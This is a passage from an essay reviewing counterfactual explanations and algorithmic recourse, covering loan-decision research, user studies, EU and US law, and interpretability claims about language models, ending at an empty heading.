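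The usefulness of a counterfactual also depends on how long the change would take. Suppose an applicant needs either $5,000 more in income or six more months in the job to qualify. If earning the raise would take six months of hard work, the applicant might as well just stay in the job and qualify anyway. But someone who needs the money now, and can switch to a better-paid job tomorrow, would rather hear about income.

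Most distance measures, including the one Wachter and colleagues suggested, rely on the second assumption. Such a measure might treat a year in the job as equivalent to an extra $5,000 of income with one lender's data and $10,000 with a competitor's. Neither figure measures how hard either change would be for a particular applicant. As for the third assumption, someone about to change jobs for better health insurance has a good reason to ignore advice to stay longer in the current one. And an applicant told only to earn more and owe less may change careers to do so, unaware that the lender also counts her years of employment.

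The fourth assumption fails whenever a model has learned, for example, that two to four years in a job is a good sign but five or more is a bad one. It also fails for most real loans, because they come with an interest rate. An applicant who follows the advice may qualify only for an expensive loan and never learn that a different change would have got her a cheap one. The lender chooses which rate to explain and could choose the most profitable one.

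A lender that knew about an applicant's health, family and plans could give her better advice, but it would have to pry into her life. Barocas and colleagues call this the autonomy paradox. One of their suggestions is a legal duty to give explanations that serve the applicant's interests, like the duty a lawyer owes a client. Their criticisms weaken the claim that people can learn what to do from a counterfactual explanation. They don't favour feature attributions, though, because they also apply to the lists of "principal reasons" that American lenders give.

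### The cheapest action instead of the nearest input

*A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) separates two questions that a refused loan applicant might ask: what profile would have got the loan, and what actions would have led to that profile. An ordinary counterfactual explanation answers the first question but not the second.

*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) proposes searching for actions directly. In its example, a refused applicant earns $75,000. With savings unchanged, the applicant would need to earn $100,000, but if people save 30% of their salary, a raise to $85,000 is enough because it also increases savings. The same reasoning reduced the income our applicant needed from 4 to 3.8.

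In general, they look for the set of actions $A$ that solves

$$\min_{A} \; \mathrm{cost}(A; x) \quad \text{such that} \quad h(x_A) \neq h(x)$$

where $x$ is the person's present situation, $h$ the model's decision, and $x_A$ the situation that Pearl's three-step procedure predicts after the actions. The cost covers only what the person does deliberately. Anything that follows from it is free.

Ignoring such effects can also make advice fail. Suppose a model predicts the yield of a rice field, and a counterfactual explanation recommends higher ground. Higher ground is colder, so moving the field there may not improve the predicted yield. Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, making the changes in a counterfactual explanation produces the predicted features only if the changed features do not affect any others. They also distinguish features that a person can change directly from those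 that change only as a result of something else. A person cannot directly raise their credit score, for example, but it may rise if they save more.

They tried the method on a German credit dataset, using four features. One 32-year-old man had asked for $1,938 over 24 months. In the nearest counterfactual he was 38, so he would have had to wait six years. The easiest set of actions was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten the loan by two months. Across 50 refused applicants, actions based on the nearest counterfactual took on average 39% more effort than the easiest ones when the model was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree.

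These reductions in effort depend on a causal diagram that the researchers assumed and on linear equations fitted to the data. The researchers also measured effort by dividing each change by the range of the feature, which is the second assumption that Barocas and colleagues criticise. A one-year wait therefore gets the same score for every borrower, although it may be trivial for one and ruinous for another.

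### When the causal model is only partly known

A lender will rarely know the true equations. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) prove in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* that, without them, a lender generally cannot guarantee that an action will work, however much data it has, unless the action has no effects on other features. This is because data cannot always determine what would happen to one particular person, the same problem that troubled Dawid.

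They offer two ways to handle this, both of which assume that the lender knows which features affect which and that no hidden factor affects several of them. The first assigns probabilities to many possible equations and recommends an action only if the model's expected output after the action clears the threshold by a margin that grows with the uncertainty. The second estimates the action's average effect on people who match the applicant on every feature the action cannot affect, instead of predicting what would happen to the individual. That is a second-rung question, so it needs weaker assumptions.

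They tested these methods on simulated loan applicants with seven features, for whom they knew the true equations. These are the results for a lender that uses logistic regression, with cost as a percentage of the features' ranges:

| How the method predicts an action's effects | Advice that worked | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| True equations | 100% | 15.8 |
| Straight-line equations fitted to data | 19% | 15.4 |
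| Curved equations fitted to data | 41% | 15.6 |
| Many possible equations, with a margin | 100% | 18.0 |
| Average effect on similar people, with a margin | 94% | 23.7 |

The 19% is the worst result in the study. Advice from the same straight-line equations worked for 80% of people when the lender used a neural network and 94% when it used a random forest. The advice probably failed so often here because the smallest recommended change takes a person only just over the boundary, so it fails if the predicted effect is even slightly too high. Recommending a fairly small additional change fixed the problem.

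Third-rung advice was sometimes less reliable. In a smaller test, where the true equations violated the first method's assumption about random variation, its advice worked for 95% of people, while the best version of the second method worked for everyone. Karimi and colleagues suggest using an individual prediction when the background factors are mostly lasting facts about the person. They say the average effect on similar people may be a better guide when those factors include circumstances that may have changed by the next application.

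### Getting accepted and getting better

Even a perfect causal model of the features can produce bad advice if it leaves out the outcome that the decision-maker is trying to predict. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) distinguishes acceptance, where the model's decision changes, from improvement, where the real outcome changes. In the paper's example, a hospital uses a model to screen visitors for Covid, partly by their symptoms. A visitor who takes cough drops may get past the model but is just as infectious.

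Their method recommends the cheapest action that makes the good outcome likely enough in reality. Since only causes of the outcome can change it, the method would recommend a vaccination but never cough drops. If the lender or hospital uses a suitably accurate model, improvement also brings a guarantee of acceptance. When an action gives a person a probability γ of the good outcome, and the model accepts anyone whose predicted probability is above $t$, the chance of acceptance is at least

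$$\frac{\gamma - t}{1 - t}$$

With γ at 0.95 and $t$ at 0.5, this comes to 0.9.

They compared the method with ordinary counterfactual explanations and with the kind of causal recourse Karimi and colleagues proposed, using four simulated datasets with known causal structure. On the three where people could game the model, both older methods led to almost no improvement. In one, an employer predicts programming skill partly from applicants' activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The older methods recommended only changes to the GitHub profile, such as uploading work more often, while the new one recommended getting a degree or more experience.

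Advice aimed at improvement takes more effort than advice aimed only at acceptance, and some applicants may just want the job. But König and colleagues found that advice aimed only at acceptance usually failed with other models trained on the same data and about as accurate, while advice aimed at improvement worked almost as well with them as with the original model. An applicant who spends months polishing a profile just to be accepted therefore risks the employer updating its model in the meantime. König and colleagues allow that gaming a model may be justified when it does something morally questionable.

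On the fourth dataset, every feature was a cause of the outcome, so nobody could game the model. Causal recourse did lead to improvement there, but for only about half of the people who followed it, because it took them only as far as the point where the model gave them a 50% chance of the good outcome.

### More approvals, more mistakes

*The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven, 2023) shows how counterfactual advice can make a lender's decisions less accurate. A lender that refuses applicants with a 10% chance of repaying is right about nine in ten of them. If those applicants follow the advice and move to the decision boundary, where people have a 50% chance of repaying, the lender approves them and is wrong about half.

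They consider two extremes. In the compliant case, people who change their features really do become as likely to repay as others with those features. In the defiant case, their chance of repaying stays the same, as with the cough drops. For the most accurate possible model, they prove that recourse raises the error rate in both cases. The increase in the compliant case is

$$r\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - q\right)$$

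where $r$ is the share of all applicants whom the lender refuses and who follow its advice, and $q$ is the proportion of them who would have repaid without changing anything. An accurate lender refuses only people who are more likely to default than repay, so $q$ is below one half and the increase is positive. In a simulated example where everyone followed the advice, the error rate rose from about 10% to 31% in the compliant case and to 50% in the defiant one.

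On real income data, the compliant assumption produced the same pattern for most models. A separate model had to estimate people's true chances in their new positions, since nobody had observed them there. With Wachter and colleagues' method, the error rate of a logistic regression rose from 21% to 30%, and those of five neural networks rose from 16% to between 27% and 38%. One exception was a model built from many small decision trees, whose error rate fell from 15% to 5% with the same method. Fokkema and colleagues suggest that the exceptions may involve models that do little better than guessing about the people they refuse, a case the theory does not cover.

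They conclude that recourse is not reliably beneficial and that researchers should rethink it. I think this goes a little too far. The error rate doesn't reflect the improvement in the compliant case, where a person's chance of repaying rises from 10% to 50%. The theorem also puts the decision boundary at even odds, and few banks would lend on those terms. If a lender required a 90% chance of repayment, about nine in ten of the people who truly reached its boundary would repay. But the warning fully applies to advice that people can follow without becoming more likely to repay, and König and colleagues found that ordinary counterfactual explanations often give such advice.

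A lender that expects people to follow its advice may also raise the threshold. Suppose everyone just below our lender's threshold of 10 can add one point to their score. The lender can then raise the threshold to 11 and still lend to the same people who would have qualified without recourse. In the defiant case, the lender makes exactly as many mistakes as it would without recourse, and applicants have done the extra work for nothing. In the compliant case, some borrowers have to become safer before they get the loan, so the error rate usually falls. Fokkema and colleagues found a clear advantage to recourse only in this situation, and even here everyone who gets a loan would have got one anyway.

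### Advice that expires

Applicants also compete with each other. Fonseca, Bell and colleagues (2023), in *Setting the Right Expectations*, simulated a lender with a fixed number of loans. It starts with 100 applicants, and in each of 50 rounds it lends to the ten with the highest scores. Those it refuses learn what score would have been enough and may try to reach it, while between eight and twelve new applicants arrive. The measure of success is

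$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{people who reached the score and got the loan}}{\text{people who reached the score}}$$

When people either did exactly what the advice said or did nothing, the advice became less reliable over time in every version of the simulation. Its reliability was close to zero when acting on it was fairly easy and at least nine new applicants arrived per round. So many people reached the required score that reaching it was no longer enough. When people improved by varying amounts, the results were more erratic. In some versions the required score fell, which made the advice reliable but meant people had worked harder than they needed to.

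These results depend on the number of loans being fixed. If our lender approves everyone who scores at least 10, one applicant's success doesn't reduce another's chances. The simulation better describes university admissions, which Fonseca and colleagues give as an example, or hiring. But a lender without a fixed quota may still refit its model after many people have acted on its advice, which is the problem of performative validity from the previous section.

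Wachter and colleagues proposed treating a counterfactual explanation as a promise, so that our applicant would get the loan after making the recommended changes, even if the model had since changed. König and colleagues object that this commits the lender to a mistake when the changes get an applicant accepted without improving their creditworthiness. A lender could avoid this by making the promise only when it has reason to expect such an improvement, or by putting an expiry date on its advice.

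### Contesting a past decision

All of this assumes that the decision was sound and that the applicant is the one who should change. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, consider an applicant who thinks the decision was wrong. Recourse concerns the next decision, and the usual accounts of it treat the lender and the applicant as cooperating. Contesting a decision already made is adversarial, because the lender may prefer that nobody finds the mistake. The information used to contest it needs only to show a serious possibility of error, enough to trigger a review, rather than prove that the lender was wrong.

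The two purposes require different counterfactuals. For recourse, a person needs to know about features they can change, such as savings. To contest a decision as discriminatory, they need to know about features the lender should not have used, such as race, gender or age, most of which are hard or impossible to change. Huang and Grote conclude that one counterfactual explanation can't be expected to serve both purposes. They imagine a job applicant, Kenji, who would have been hired with one more year of experience and would also have been hired if he were white. They argue that he should be able to rely on the counterfactual about race even if the extra year is the smaller change by the employer's measure.

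Finding the right counterfactual gets harder as the number of forbidden features grows. A woman who is not white might find that she would still have been rejected as a white woman or as a man of her own race, but would have got an interview as a white man. Testing race and gender separately would miss this. With $n$ features that each have two values, there are $2^n - 1$ combinations to check, which is 3 for two features and 1,023 for ten. Huang and Grote treat this growth as a serious drawback. But a computer could check every combination of a short list of protected characteristics in moments, so I suspect the harder problem is getting the decision-maker to run the checks and report the results.

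A true counterfactual about the right feature may still not be enough to contest a decision. Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder, was the subject of a discrimination lawsuit over personality tests that employers used to screen applicants for low-skill service jobs. Knowing that a better test result would have got him an interview would help his case, but he would also have to show that his condition lowered the result and that it had little bearing on the work. He had reports from previous jobs to support the second point. Another applicant with the same score and explanation might have no such evidence.

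Huang and Grote give two further cases in which nobody has discriminated. In the first, a hospital's model predicts that a man called Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and the explanation is that the prediction would have been different if he were not vegan. The pattern is sensible in general, since vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But it doesn't apply to Yaojun, who has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. The explanation gives him good grounds to object, if he knows enough about diet, anaemia and his own condition to recognise them.

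In the second case, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. If the explanation states a debt-to-income ratio that would have been low enough, and she knows that hers is already lower, she has found the error. But the explanation may happen to mention something else, which wouldn't reveal it. Huang and Grote propose a simpler and better alternative, in which the bank shows her the data it holds and asks whether they are correct.

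Huang and Grote propose letting people put a limited number of their own questions to the model. Behm could ask what would have happened if his test result had been better, and then if he were of another race. This takes the choice of explanation away from the employer and lets people use what they know about themselves. The limit is meant to protect the model and other people's data. Because people could easily waste their few questions, Huang and Grote would also provide case workers who know the law and the field and could suggest what to ask. They acknowledge that counterfactual explanations would then no longer be a cheap solution that works by itself.

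### Race as an entry in a file

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, urge caution about counterfactuals that change a person's race or gender, such as asking what a model would have done if an applicant were white. They argue that these counterfactuals can presuppose an incoherent account of what race and gender are, and that it often may not be possible to change someone's social category while leaving the rest of the person as they were.

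The difficulty is greatest for counterfactuals about the world. If our applicant had been of another race, she might have grown up in a different district, gone to a different school and inherited a different amount of money. It's unclear which of these facts should change along with her race. Some people would say that being treated in certain ways is part of belonging to a race, in which case it's impossible to change only her race.

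A counterfactual about the model avoids the puzzle because it changes only an entry in a file. If the lender records race, and changing that entry turns a refusal into an approval, the lender has treated race as a reason for refusing her. We can see that this is a problem without a theory of race. But if the lender does not record race, there is no entry to change. Suppose that it deducts half a point for living in a certain district, as in an earlier example, and that most people there belong to a minority. Changing the district would reveal the deduction, but to decide whether it amounts to racial discrimination, one would also need to know who lives there and why the lender made the rule.

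### What the law asks for

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to contest them and a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. On 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), the EU Court of Justice explained what this information has to include. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment.

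The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a form that she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court added that the national court could find it sufficient to tell her how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

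This comes close to endorsing counterfactual explanations, and it seems to refer to counterfactuals about the model, since it concerns variations in the data. "With an income of £40,000 you would have got the loan" looks like the kind of statement the Court had in mind. But the Court said only that such an explanation could be sufficient, without requiring one, and did not say which variations a company has to report. It also said the information is meant to help people use their other rights, including the right to contest the decision. If Huang and Grote are right, a single variation chosen by the company will often fail to help people use those rights.

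American credit law instead requires lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal. According to Barocas and colleagues, the lender sends these reasons in an adverse-action notice, usually lists no more than four, and may not leave out any principal reason. The official guidance suggests finding them by looking for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either of people who were only just approved or of all applicants.

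Neither method identifies what would have changed the decision. Our applicant earned 6 points for income and 2 for savings, while the average applicant earned 8 and 3. By the second method, the lender would list income first and savings second. Her shortfalls of 2 and 1 are the same size as her Shapley values with the average applicant as the baseline, so the American guidance in effect describes a feature attribution. The lender also doesn't need to give figures or even a direction in the notice. It can list "length of residence" without stating whether the period was too short.

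The European approach is more useful for recourse, because the applicant learns of one change that would have been enough to get the loan. But an applicant who wants to contest the decision may not learn from either approach that race affected it. A lender that gives only the counterfactuals that are easiest to act on may never mention race, whereas the American rules would require it to do so if race was a principal reason. Yet in a model with dozens of features, a small deduction for race might not be among the four largest shortfalls, even if removing it would have been enough to get the applicant the loan.

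## What people learn from counterfactual explanations

An applicant must understand an explanation to act on it or use it to contest a decision. Many researchers expect counterfactual explanations to be easy to understand because people seem to explain things to each other in much the same way. This argument for ranking counterfactual explanations highly comes from psychology and doesn't depend on Pearl's ladder.

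### Why this instead of that

The usual source for the argument is a 2019 review by the computer scientist Tim Miller, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*. Drawing on the philosopher Peter Lipton, among others, Miller argued that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else, even if they don't mention the alternative. An applicant who asks why the lender refused her usually wants to know why it didn't approve her. A good answer gives a difference between the two cases and leaves out what they have in common. A counterfactual explanation has this form because it compares her application with one that the lender would have approved.

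Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer write in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022) that people spontaneously imagine how things could have gone differently, especially after bad or unexpected outcomes. These thoughts seem to help them plan. For example, someone who thinks "I would have got high marks if I had studied more" may study more next time.

The psychologist Ruth Byrne has a theory that people think of two possibilities when they hear a counterfactual, but at first only one when they hear a causal statement. *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) illustrates this with an exam. "Because I had extra time I got high marks" at first brings only that success to mind. "If I had had extra time I would have got high marks" brings to mind both the imagined success and the actual failure. Eye-tracking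 evidence supports the theory. People who hear a counterfactual look at pictures of both possibilities, while people who hear a causal statement look only at the picture of the facts. Thinking of two possibilities gives people more information but also takes more effort, so the theory doesn't imply that counterfactuals are easier to understand.

The argument from contrast also has a gap, because a feature attribution can answer a contrastive question too if its baseline is an applicant who was barely approved.

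People don't always favour counterfactuals when they do the explaining, either. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a study in which people who reflected on an imagined misfortune came up with twice as many causal explanations as counterfactual thoughts. People can also see one thing as the cause of an outcome and another as the change that would have prevented it. According to Celar and Byrne, people tend to say that a drunk driver caused a crash, but that it wouldn't have happened if the victim had taken another route home.

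Experiments with users could settle some of this, but most researchers who propose new methods don't run any. Warren and colleagues cite a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations, only 21% of which included a user test.

### Liking an explanation and learning from it

An explanation might make people more satisfied, help them predict what the model will do, or give them more accurate beliefs about the world, and it can do one of these without the others. A fluent explanation may please people who learn nothing from it, and a loan applicant who can predict all of a lender's decisions may still be wrong about why people repay their loans.

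People can predict what a model will do without knowing how it works. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* calls this functional understanding, and gives the example of knowing that a switch turns on a light. Structural understanding means knowing about the circuit, which also helps people understand other electrical devices. A single counterfactual gives people something closer to functional understanding, like being told what one switch does.

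Warren and colleagues measured how satisfied people were and how well they could predict a system's decisions. Their 127 participants used a simulated app that judges whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving, based on units drunk, weight, drinking time, gender and whether the person has eaten. In the first phase, participants guessed the app's decision about 40 people and saw the right answer after each guess. One group also saw a counterfactual, for example that John would have been under the limit with 3 units instead of 4. A second group saw a causal explanation, for example that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units. A control group saw only the decision. All three groups then judged 40 new cases without feedback.

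| Group | Correct predictions, both phases | Satisfaction (out of 40) | Trust (out of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Control | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

Half of the cases were over the limit, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The counterfactual group did reliably better than the control group, but not reliably better than the causal group. It was much more satisfied and trusting than the causal group, but not reliably more so than the control group. Participants seem to have disliked the causal explanations more than they liked the counterfactuals. This isn't very surprising, since "because he drank 4 units" only repeats a number that was already on the screen.

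Between the first phase and the second, participants got better at judging cases by gender or by whether the person had eaten, but not by units, weight or time. This happened whichever explanation they saw. Warren and colleagues suggest that people learn more easily about features with only a few possible values. If so, counterfactuals about income, which can take thousands of values, would be harder to learn from.

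### Familiar and unfamiliar decisions

Celar and Byrne ran four experiments with a similar design. Participants rated the helpfulness of explanations for 16 decisions and then judged 16 new cases without help. Half the participants used the alcohol app, and the other half used a made-up app that judges whether chemicals are safe to handle. The chemical app had the same numbers and logic but unfamiliar labels such as "PNEC rating".

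In the first experiment, 177 people predicted the app's decisions. They rated counterfactual explanations as more helpful than causal ones, but the two kinds led to equally accurate predictions. Accuracy was 66% for alcohol and 56% for chemicals. People already know something about alcohol, so the 56%, which is not far above chance, is the better guide to how much they learned from the explanations and examples.

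In the second experiment, 173 people imagined themselves in the new cases and decided whether they would drive or handle the chemical. This time the counterfactual group agreed with the app more often than the causal group. Celar and Byrne take this as evidence that counterfactuals help people with their own decisions, which would support using them for recourse.

The details are less encouraging, because people who had seen counterfactuals were more willing than the causal group to drive or handle the chemical, whether the app classified it as safe or unsafe. They agreed with the app about 15 percentage points more often in the safe cases and about 8 points less often in the unsafe ones. Celar and Byrne suggest that explanations help most when they mention a bad outcome, which counterfactuals do when the real outcome was good. But the new cases came without explanations, and a simpler possibility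 is that the counterfactuals made people bolder, which raised their overall agreement with the app because the effect was larger in the safe cases.

In the last two experiments, the app got every decision wrong, and counterfactual explanations no longer had a reliable advantage in how helpful people found them or how often people agreed with the app. With alcohol, people agreed with it only 42% or 43% of the time, apparently because they trusted their own knowledge instead. With chemicals, they agreed 52% or 53% of the time.

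Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, found a sharper split between users' sense of understanding and their ability to predict a system's advice. They tested a simulated app that advises people with diabetes on insulin doses. Some users saw contrastive rules, which explain why the app gave one piece of advice instead of another, and others saw contrasting examples. According to Warren and colleagues' summary, the rules helped users identify the feature that decided the advice and made them feel they understood it better. But neither rules nor examples helped users predict what the app would advise, and users tended to follow its advice even when it was wrong.

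### Close counterfactuals and plausible ones

Researchers often require the altered input in a counterfactual to be plausible, but nobody had checked whether this helps users. Kuhl and colleagues asked which kind of counterfactual helps people learn, and they expected plausibility to help.

The participants played a game in which they ran a zoo for aliens. In each of 12 rounds, they chose up to six leaves from each of five plants, and the pack of aliens grew or shrank depending on the diet. Players weren't told that the second plant made the pack grow only when combined with one or two leaves of the fourth plant or at least four leaves of the fifth. After every two rounds, they saw what they could have chosen to get a better result. One group saw the closest counterfactual, and the other saw only combinations from the data used to train the model.

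The group that saw the closest counterfactuals ended up with larger packs. The difference was reliable only in the last two rounds, where it was large. Each round multiplies the existing pack, so a few better choices in the middle of the game could produce such a gap. The two groups gave the explanations similar ratings.

Players who did better were no better at identifying which plants mattered. When Kuhl and colleagues asked, the closest group classified 2.9 of the five plants correctly on average and the plausible group 3.2, where guessing would give 2.5. The closest group had gained some functional understanding without much structural understanding.

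One reason for the result may be that a small change is easier to follow than a large one. Another possible reason, which Kuhl and colleagues point out, is that players don't know what a normal diet looks like on an alien planet, so plausibility means little there. Loan applicants do know what a normal income looks like, so the result may not apply to them. People also don't always choose the change that a computer measures as closest. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), which includes a two-day study of 41 people facing realistic credit decisions, supports measuring the difficulty of changes separately for each person.

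### Counterfactuals against feature attributions

None of these experiments included feature attributions such as SHAP. The closest comparison was a causal explanation that identified one feature but not how much it mattered. If counterfactuals work better than that, or better than no explanation, it doesn't follow that they should rank above attributions.

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, compared counterfactuals directly with SHAP values. They asked 288 people to approve or reject loan applications and paid them 12p for each decision that matched the true outcome in the data. Participants practised on eight applications with feedback, then decided eight more without it. Some had no AI help. Others saw an AI's prediction, its confidence and its general accuracy, either alone or with one of four kinds of explanation,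 which included a bar chart of SHAP values and three counterfactuals from DiCE. The AI was wrong about three of the last eight applications.

Cau and Spano predicted that SHAP would lead to the most accurate decisions. Both SHAP and counterfactuals seemed to improve accuracy, but neither effect met the strict threshold the researchers had set in advance to allow for running several tests. SHAP multiplied the odds of a correct decision by about 1.4 and counterfactuals by about 1.5, a difference so small that it could easily be chance.

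Their abstract nevertheless says that counterfactuals improved overall accuracy. That claim relies on a later analysis that separated the applications the AI got right from those it got wrong. Its estimates suggest that counterfactuals helped people when the AI was wrong and made little difference when it was right. If this held up, it would mean that counterfactuals help people catch the AI's mistakes, but it comes from three applications and a test that Cau and Spano hadn't planned.

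Participants found the counterfactuals harder to understand than the SHAP charts but decided at least as well with them. In the alcohol experiments, people preferred counterfactuals but didn't predict the app's output any better with them than with causal explanations. In both cases, people's opinion of an explanation was not a good guide to how much it helped them.

Other direct comparisons don't consistently favour either side. Cau and Spano cite a 2022 study by Wang and Yin that used predictions of reoffending. For people with some knowledge of the subject, attributions came closer than counterfactuals to meeting the study's goals, which included understanding the model and knowing when to trust it. Warren and colleagues cite another study in which explanations of how the input would have to change helped people spot unfairness in individual cases better than several alternatives did.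 In interviews for *Clinicians' Voice* (2024), clinicians tended to prefer importance scores because they were quick to read, though counterfactuals could offer more insight to those who took the time.

The evidence therefore supports only the claim that counterfactuals can help people more than no explanation does. It doesn't show that they help more than attributions, nor does it show that the two are equally good, because most of these experiments had only 40 to 50 people in each group. With groups that small, a difference of two or three percentage points, like the one between Warren and colleagues' counterfactual and causal groups, could be real and still go undetected.

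Most participants were also volunteers recruited online, who spent less than half an hour judging strangers, chemicals or aliens for a few pounds or dollars. Some weren't paying attention, and Kuhl and colleagues had to discard 26 of their 100 players. Someone who has been refused a mortgage has far more reason to study an explanation, and may also be upset or suspicious of the lender. The apps had simple rules and about five features, whereas a real lender's model may have hundreds. None of the experiments followed people for months to see whether they acted on what they had read.

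### Taking facts about a model for facts about the world

A person can understand a counterfactual explanation and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, point out that asking why a system refused someone credit is different from asking why that person isn't creditworthy. They say that even data scientists with experience in causal inference have trouble with this distinction.

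In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) tested whether ordinary readers make this mistake. Their 93 participants imagined that a friend called Tom had asked for advice on getting a higher salary, and they considered nine factors. Some, such as an advanced degree, plausibly raise salaries. Others, such as renting a penthouse or getting expensive haircuts, are more likely to result from a high salary. The rest, such as owning an office plant, seem unrelated to salary.

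Tešić and Hahn divided the participants into three groups. The control group heard nothing about AI. The prediction group learned that an AI system had used these factors to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000. The explanation group also saw a counterfactual for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant. For each factor, participants then rated from 0 to 100 to what extent they would expect people with it to earn more, how confident they were, and whether they would recommend that Tom acquire it to try to raise his salary.

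Participants' recommendations are the best test of what they thought would cause a higher salary, because a factor can predict wealth without causing it. A penthouse, for example, may be a good sign that someone is rich, but renting one isn't a way to become rich. The explanation group gave reliably stronger recommendations than both other groups, while the prediction group's recommendations were no different from the control group's. Yet the counterfactuals didn't reliably change how well people thought the factors predicted salary, so participants had become readier to treat the AI's predictors as causes, not simply more impressed by the AI.

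The effect was small, with an η² of 0.03, meaning that people's group accounted for about 3% of the variation in their ratings. It appeared for most factors but not reliably for education or for public versus private sector, perhaps because people already thought that these affected salary. Tešić and Hahn expect a larger effect in unfamiliar fields, where people have fewer existing beliefs.

Their second experiment had 271 new participants and tested a warning shown to half of each group. In the explanation group, the warning said that AI systems learn correlations, that the factors might not cause higher salaries, and that the explanations were about those correlations too. It had its own page, and participants saw a reminder before the questions.

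Without the note, the explanation group again gave the strongest recommendations, but this time the prediction group also gave stronger ones than the control group. With the note, the explanation group's recommendations were about as strong as the prediction group's. The warning seems to have removed the extra effect of the counterfactuals, but not the effect of hearing about the AI. In the appendix to their preprint, Tešić and Hahn report that people who saw both the counterfactuals and the note still gave reliably stronger recommendations than the control group. A lender's warning would probably have less effect, since few lenders would give it its own page and repeat it.

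Some participants may have had a sensible reason for their answers. They were looking for advice for Tom, and the explanations seemed to be a reply. In ordinary conversation, mentioning an office plant at that point would suggest that Tom should buy one. This might explain part of the effect, but it doesn't make the effect harmless, because refused applicants also look for advice in the explanations they read.

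The harm from this mistake depends on what the person wants. Tom wants a higher salary, and changing an AI's prediction of his salary won't get him one. Our applicant wants the loan approved, so a counterfactual about the lender's model is still useful to her, as long as she doesn't conclude that getting the loan means she can afford it.

Tešić and Hahn didn't show any participants a feature attribution, such as a chart with a long bar for "office plant", which might mislead people as much as a counterfactual does. The researchers suspect that counterfactuals are especially risky because people so often use them to talk about causes, but testing that would require a group that saw the chart instead.

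## Counterfactual claims about language models

The lender's formula takes two numbers and always gives the same score for them. Suppose the lender instead gives applicants' letters to a large language model, a neural network trained to continue text, and asks it whether to approve each loan. A letter has no income column to edit, so one could either change "£30,000" to "£40,000" or add a sentence about a promotion, and it isn't obvious which change is smaller. The lender may also get a different reply if it submits the same letter twice, because these models usually pick their words partly at random.

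Researchers can also change what happens inside the model. As the network processes a text, each part computes numbers, called activations, and passes them to later parts. Researchers can record these numbers, overwrite them and see what happens to the output. A counterfactual about a language model may therefore concern a different text or a different activation, and in either case researchers have to decide how to handle the randomness.

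### What probes and patches show

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that interpretability researchers often draw counterfactual, or third-rung, conclusions from evidence on a lower rung.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some property of a text from the model's activations. In one of Joshi and colleagues' examples, a probe predicts a text's sentiment from the activations in the model's twelfth layer with 92% accuracy. This is first-rung evidence. It shows that researchers can extract the sentiment from that layer, but the model may not use it. Probes can identify parts of speech from the activations of BERT, an older language model, with over 97% accuracy. Yet when other researchers removed the information that such probes relied on, BERT predicted missing words about as well as before.

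Second-rung evidence comes from changing the activations. In ablation, researchers delete an activation, for example by setting it to zero or its average. In activation patching, they replace it with the value it takes on another input. For example, they can patch activations from negative reviews into the twelfth layer while the model processes positive ones, and count how often its classification changes. For one particular review that the model called positive, a third-rung question is whether the model would have called it negative if the twelfth layer's activations had been different.

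Joshi and colleagues compare what people want to conclude from three popular methods with what the methods show:

| Method | Conclusion people want to draw | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as combinations of a few "features" from a long list | The features correspond to a unique set of concepts (third rung) | These features reproduce the activations well (first rung) |
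| Automatic descriptions of features | The feature stands for the concept described (third rung) | The description predicts when the feature is active (first rung) |
| Circuit discovery, which looks for the parts of a network behind a behaviour | This circuit is a key cause of the behaviour (third rung) | Ablating it changes the behaviour on the prompts tested (second rung) |

The gaps are real, but not all of them are between rungs. A claim that a set of features is unique means that no other set would do as well, which isn't a claim about what would have happened in a particular case. Even complete third-rung knowledge about one circuit wouldn't show that no other circuit has the same effect. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix, where they treat uniqueness as a separate problem of ruling out alternatives.

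In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, between 47% and 54% used wording that implied a higher rung than the evidence supported, depending on whether phrases like "the circuit" count as claims of uniqueness. Language models did most of the classifying, and their classifications agreed only moderately. The study also counted "may encode" as "encodes", so it measures how a hasty reader might interpret these papers rather than what their authors believe.

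### Running the model again

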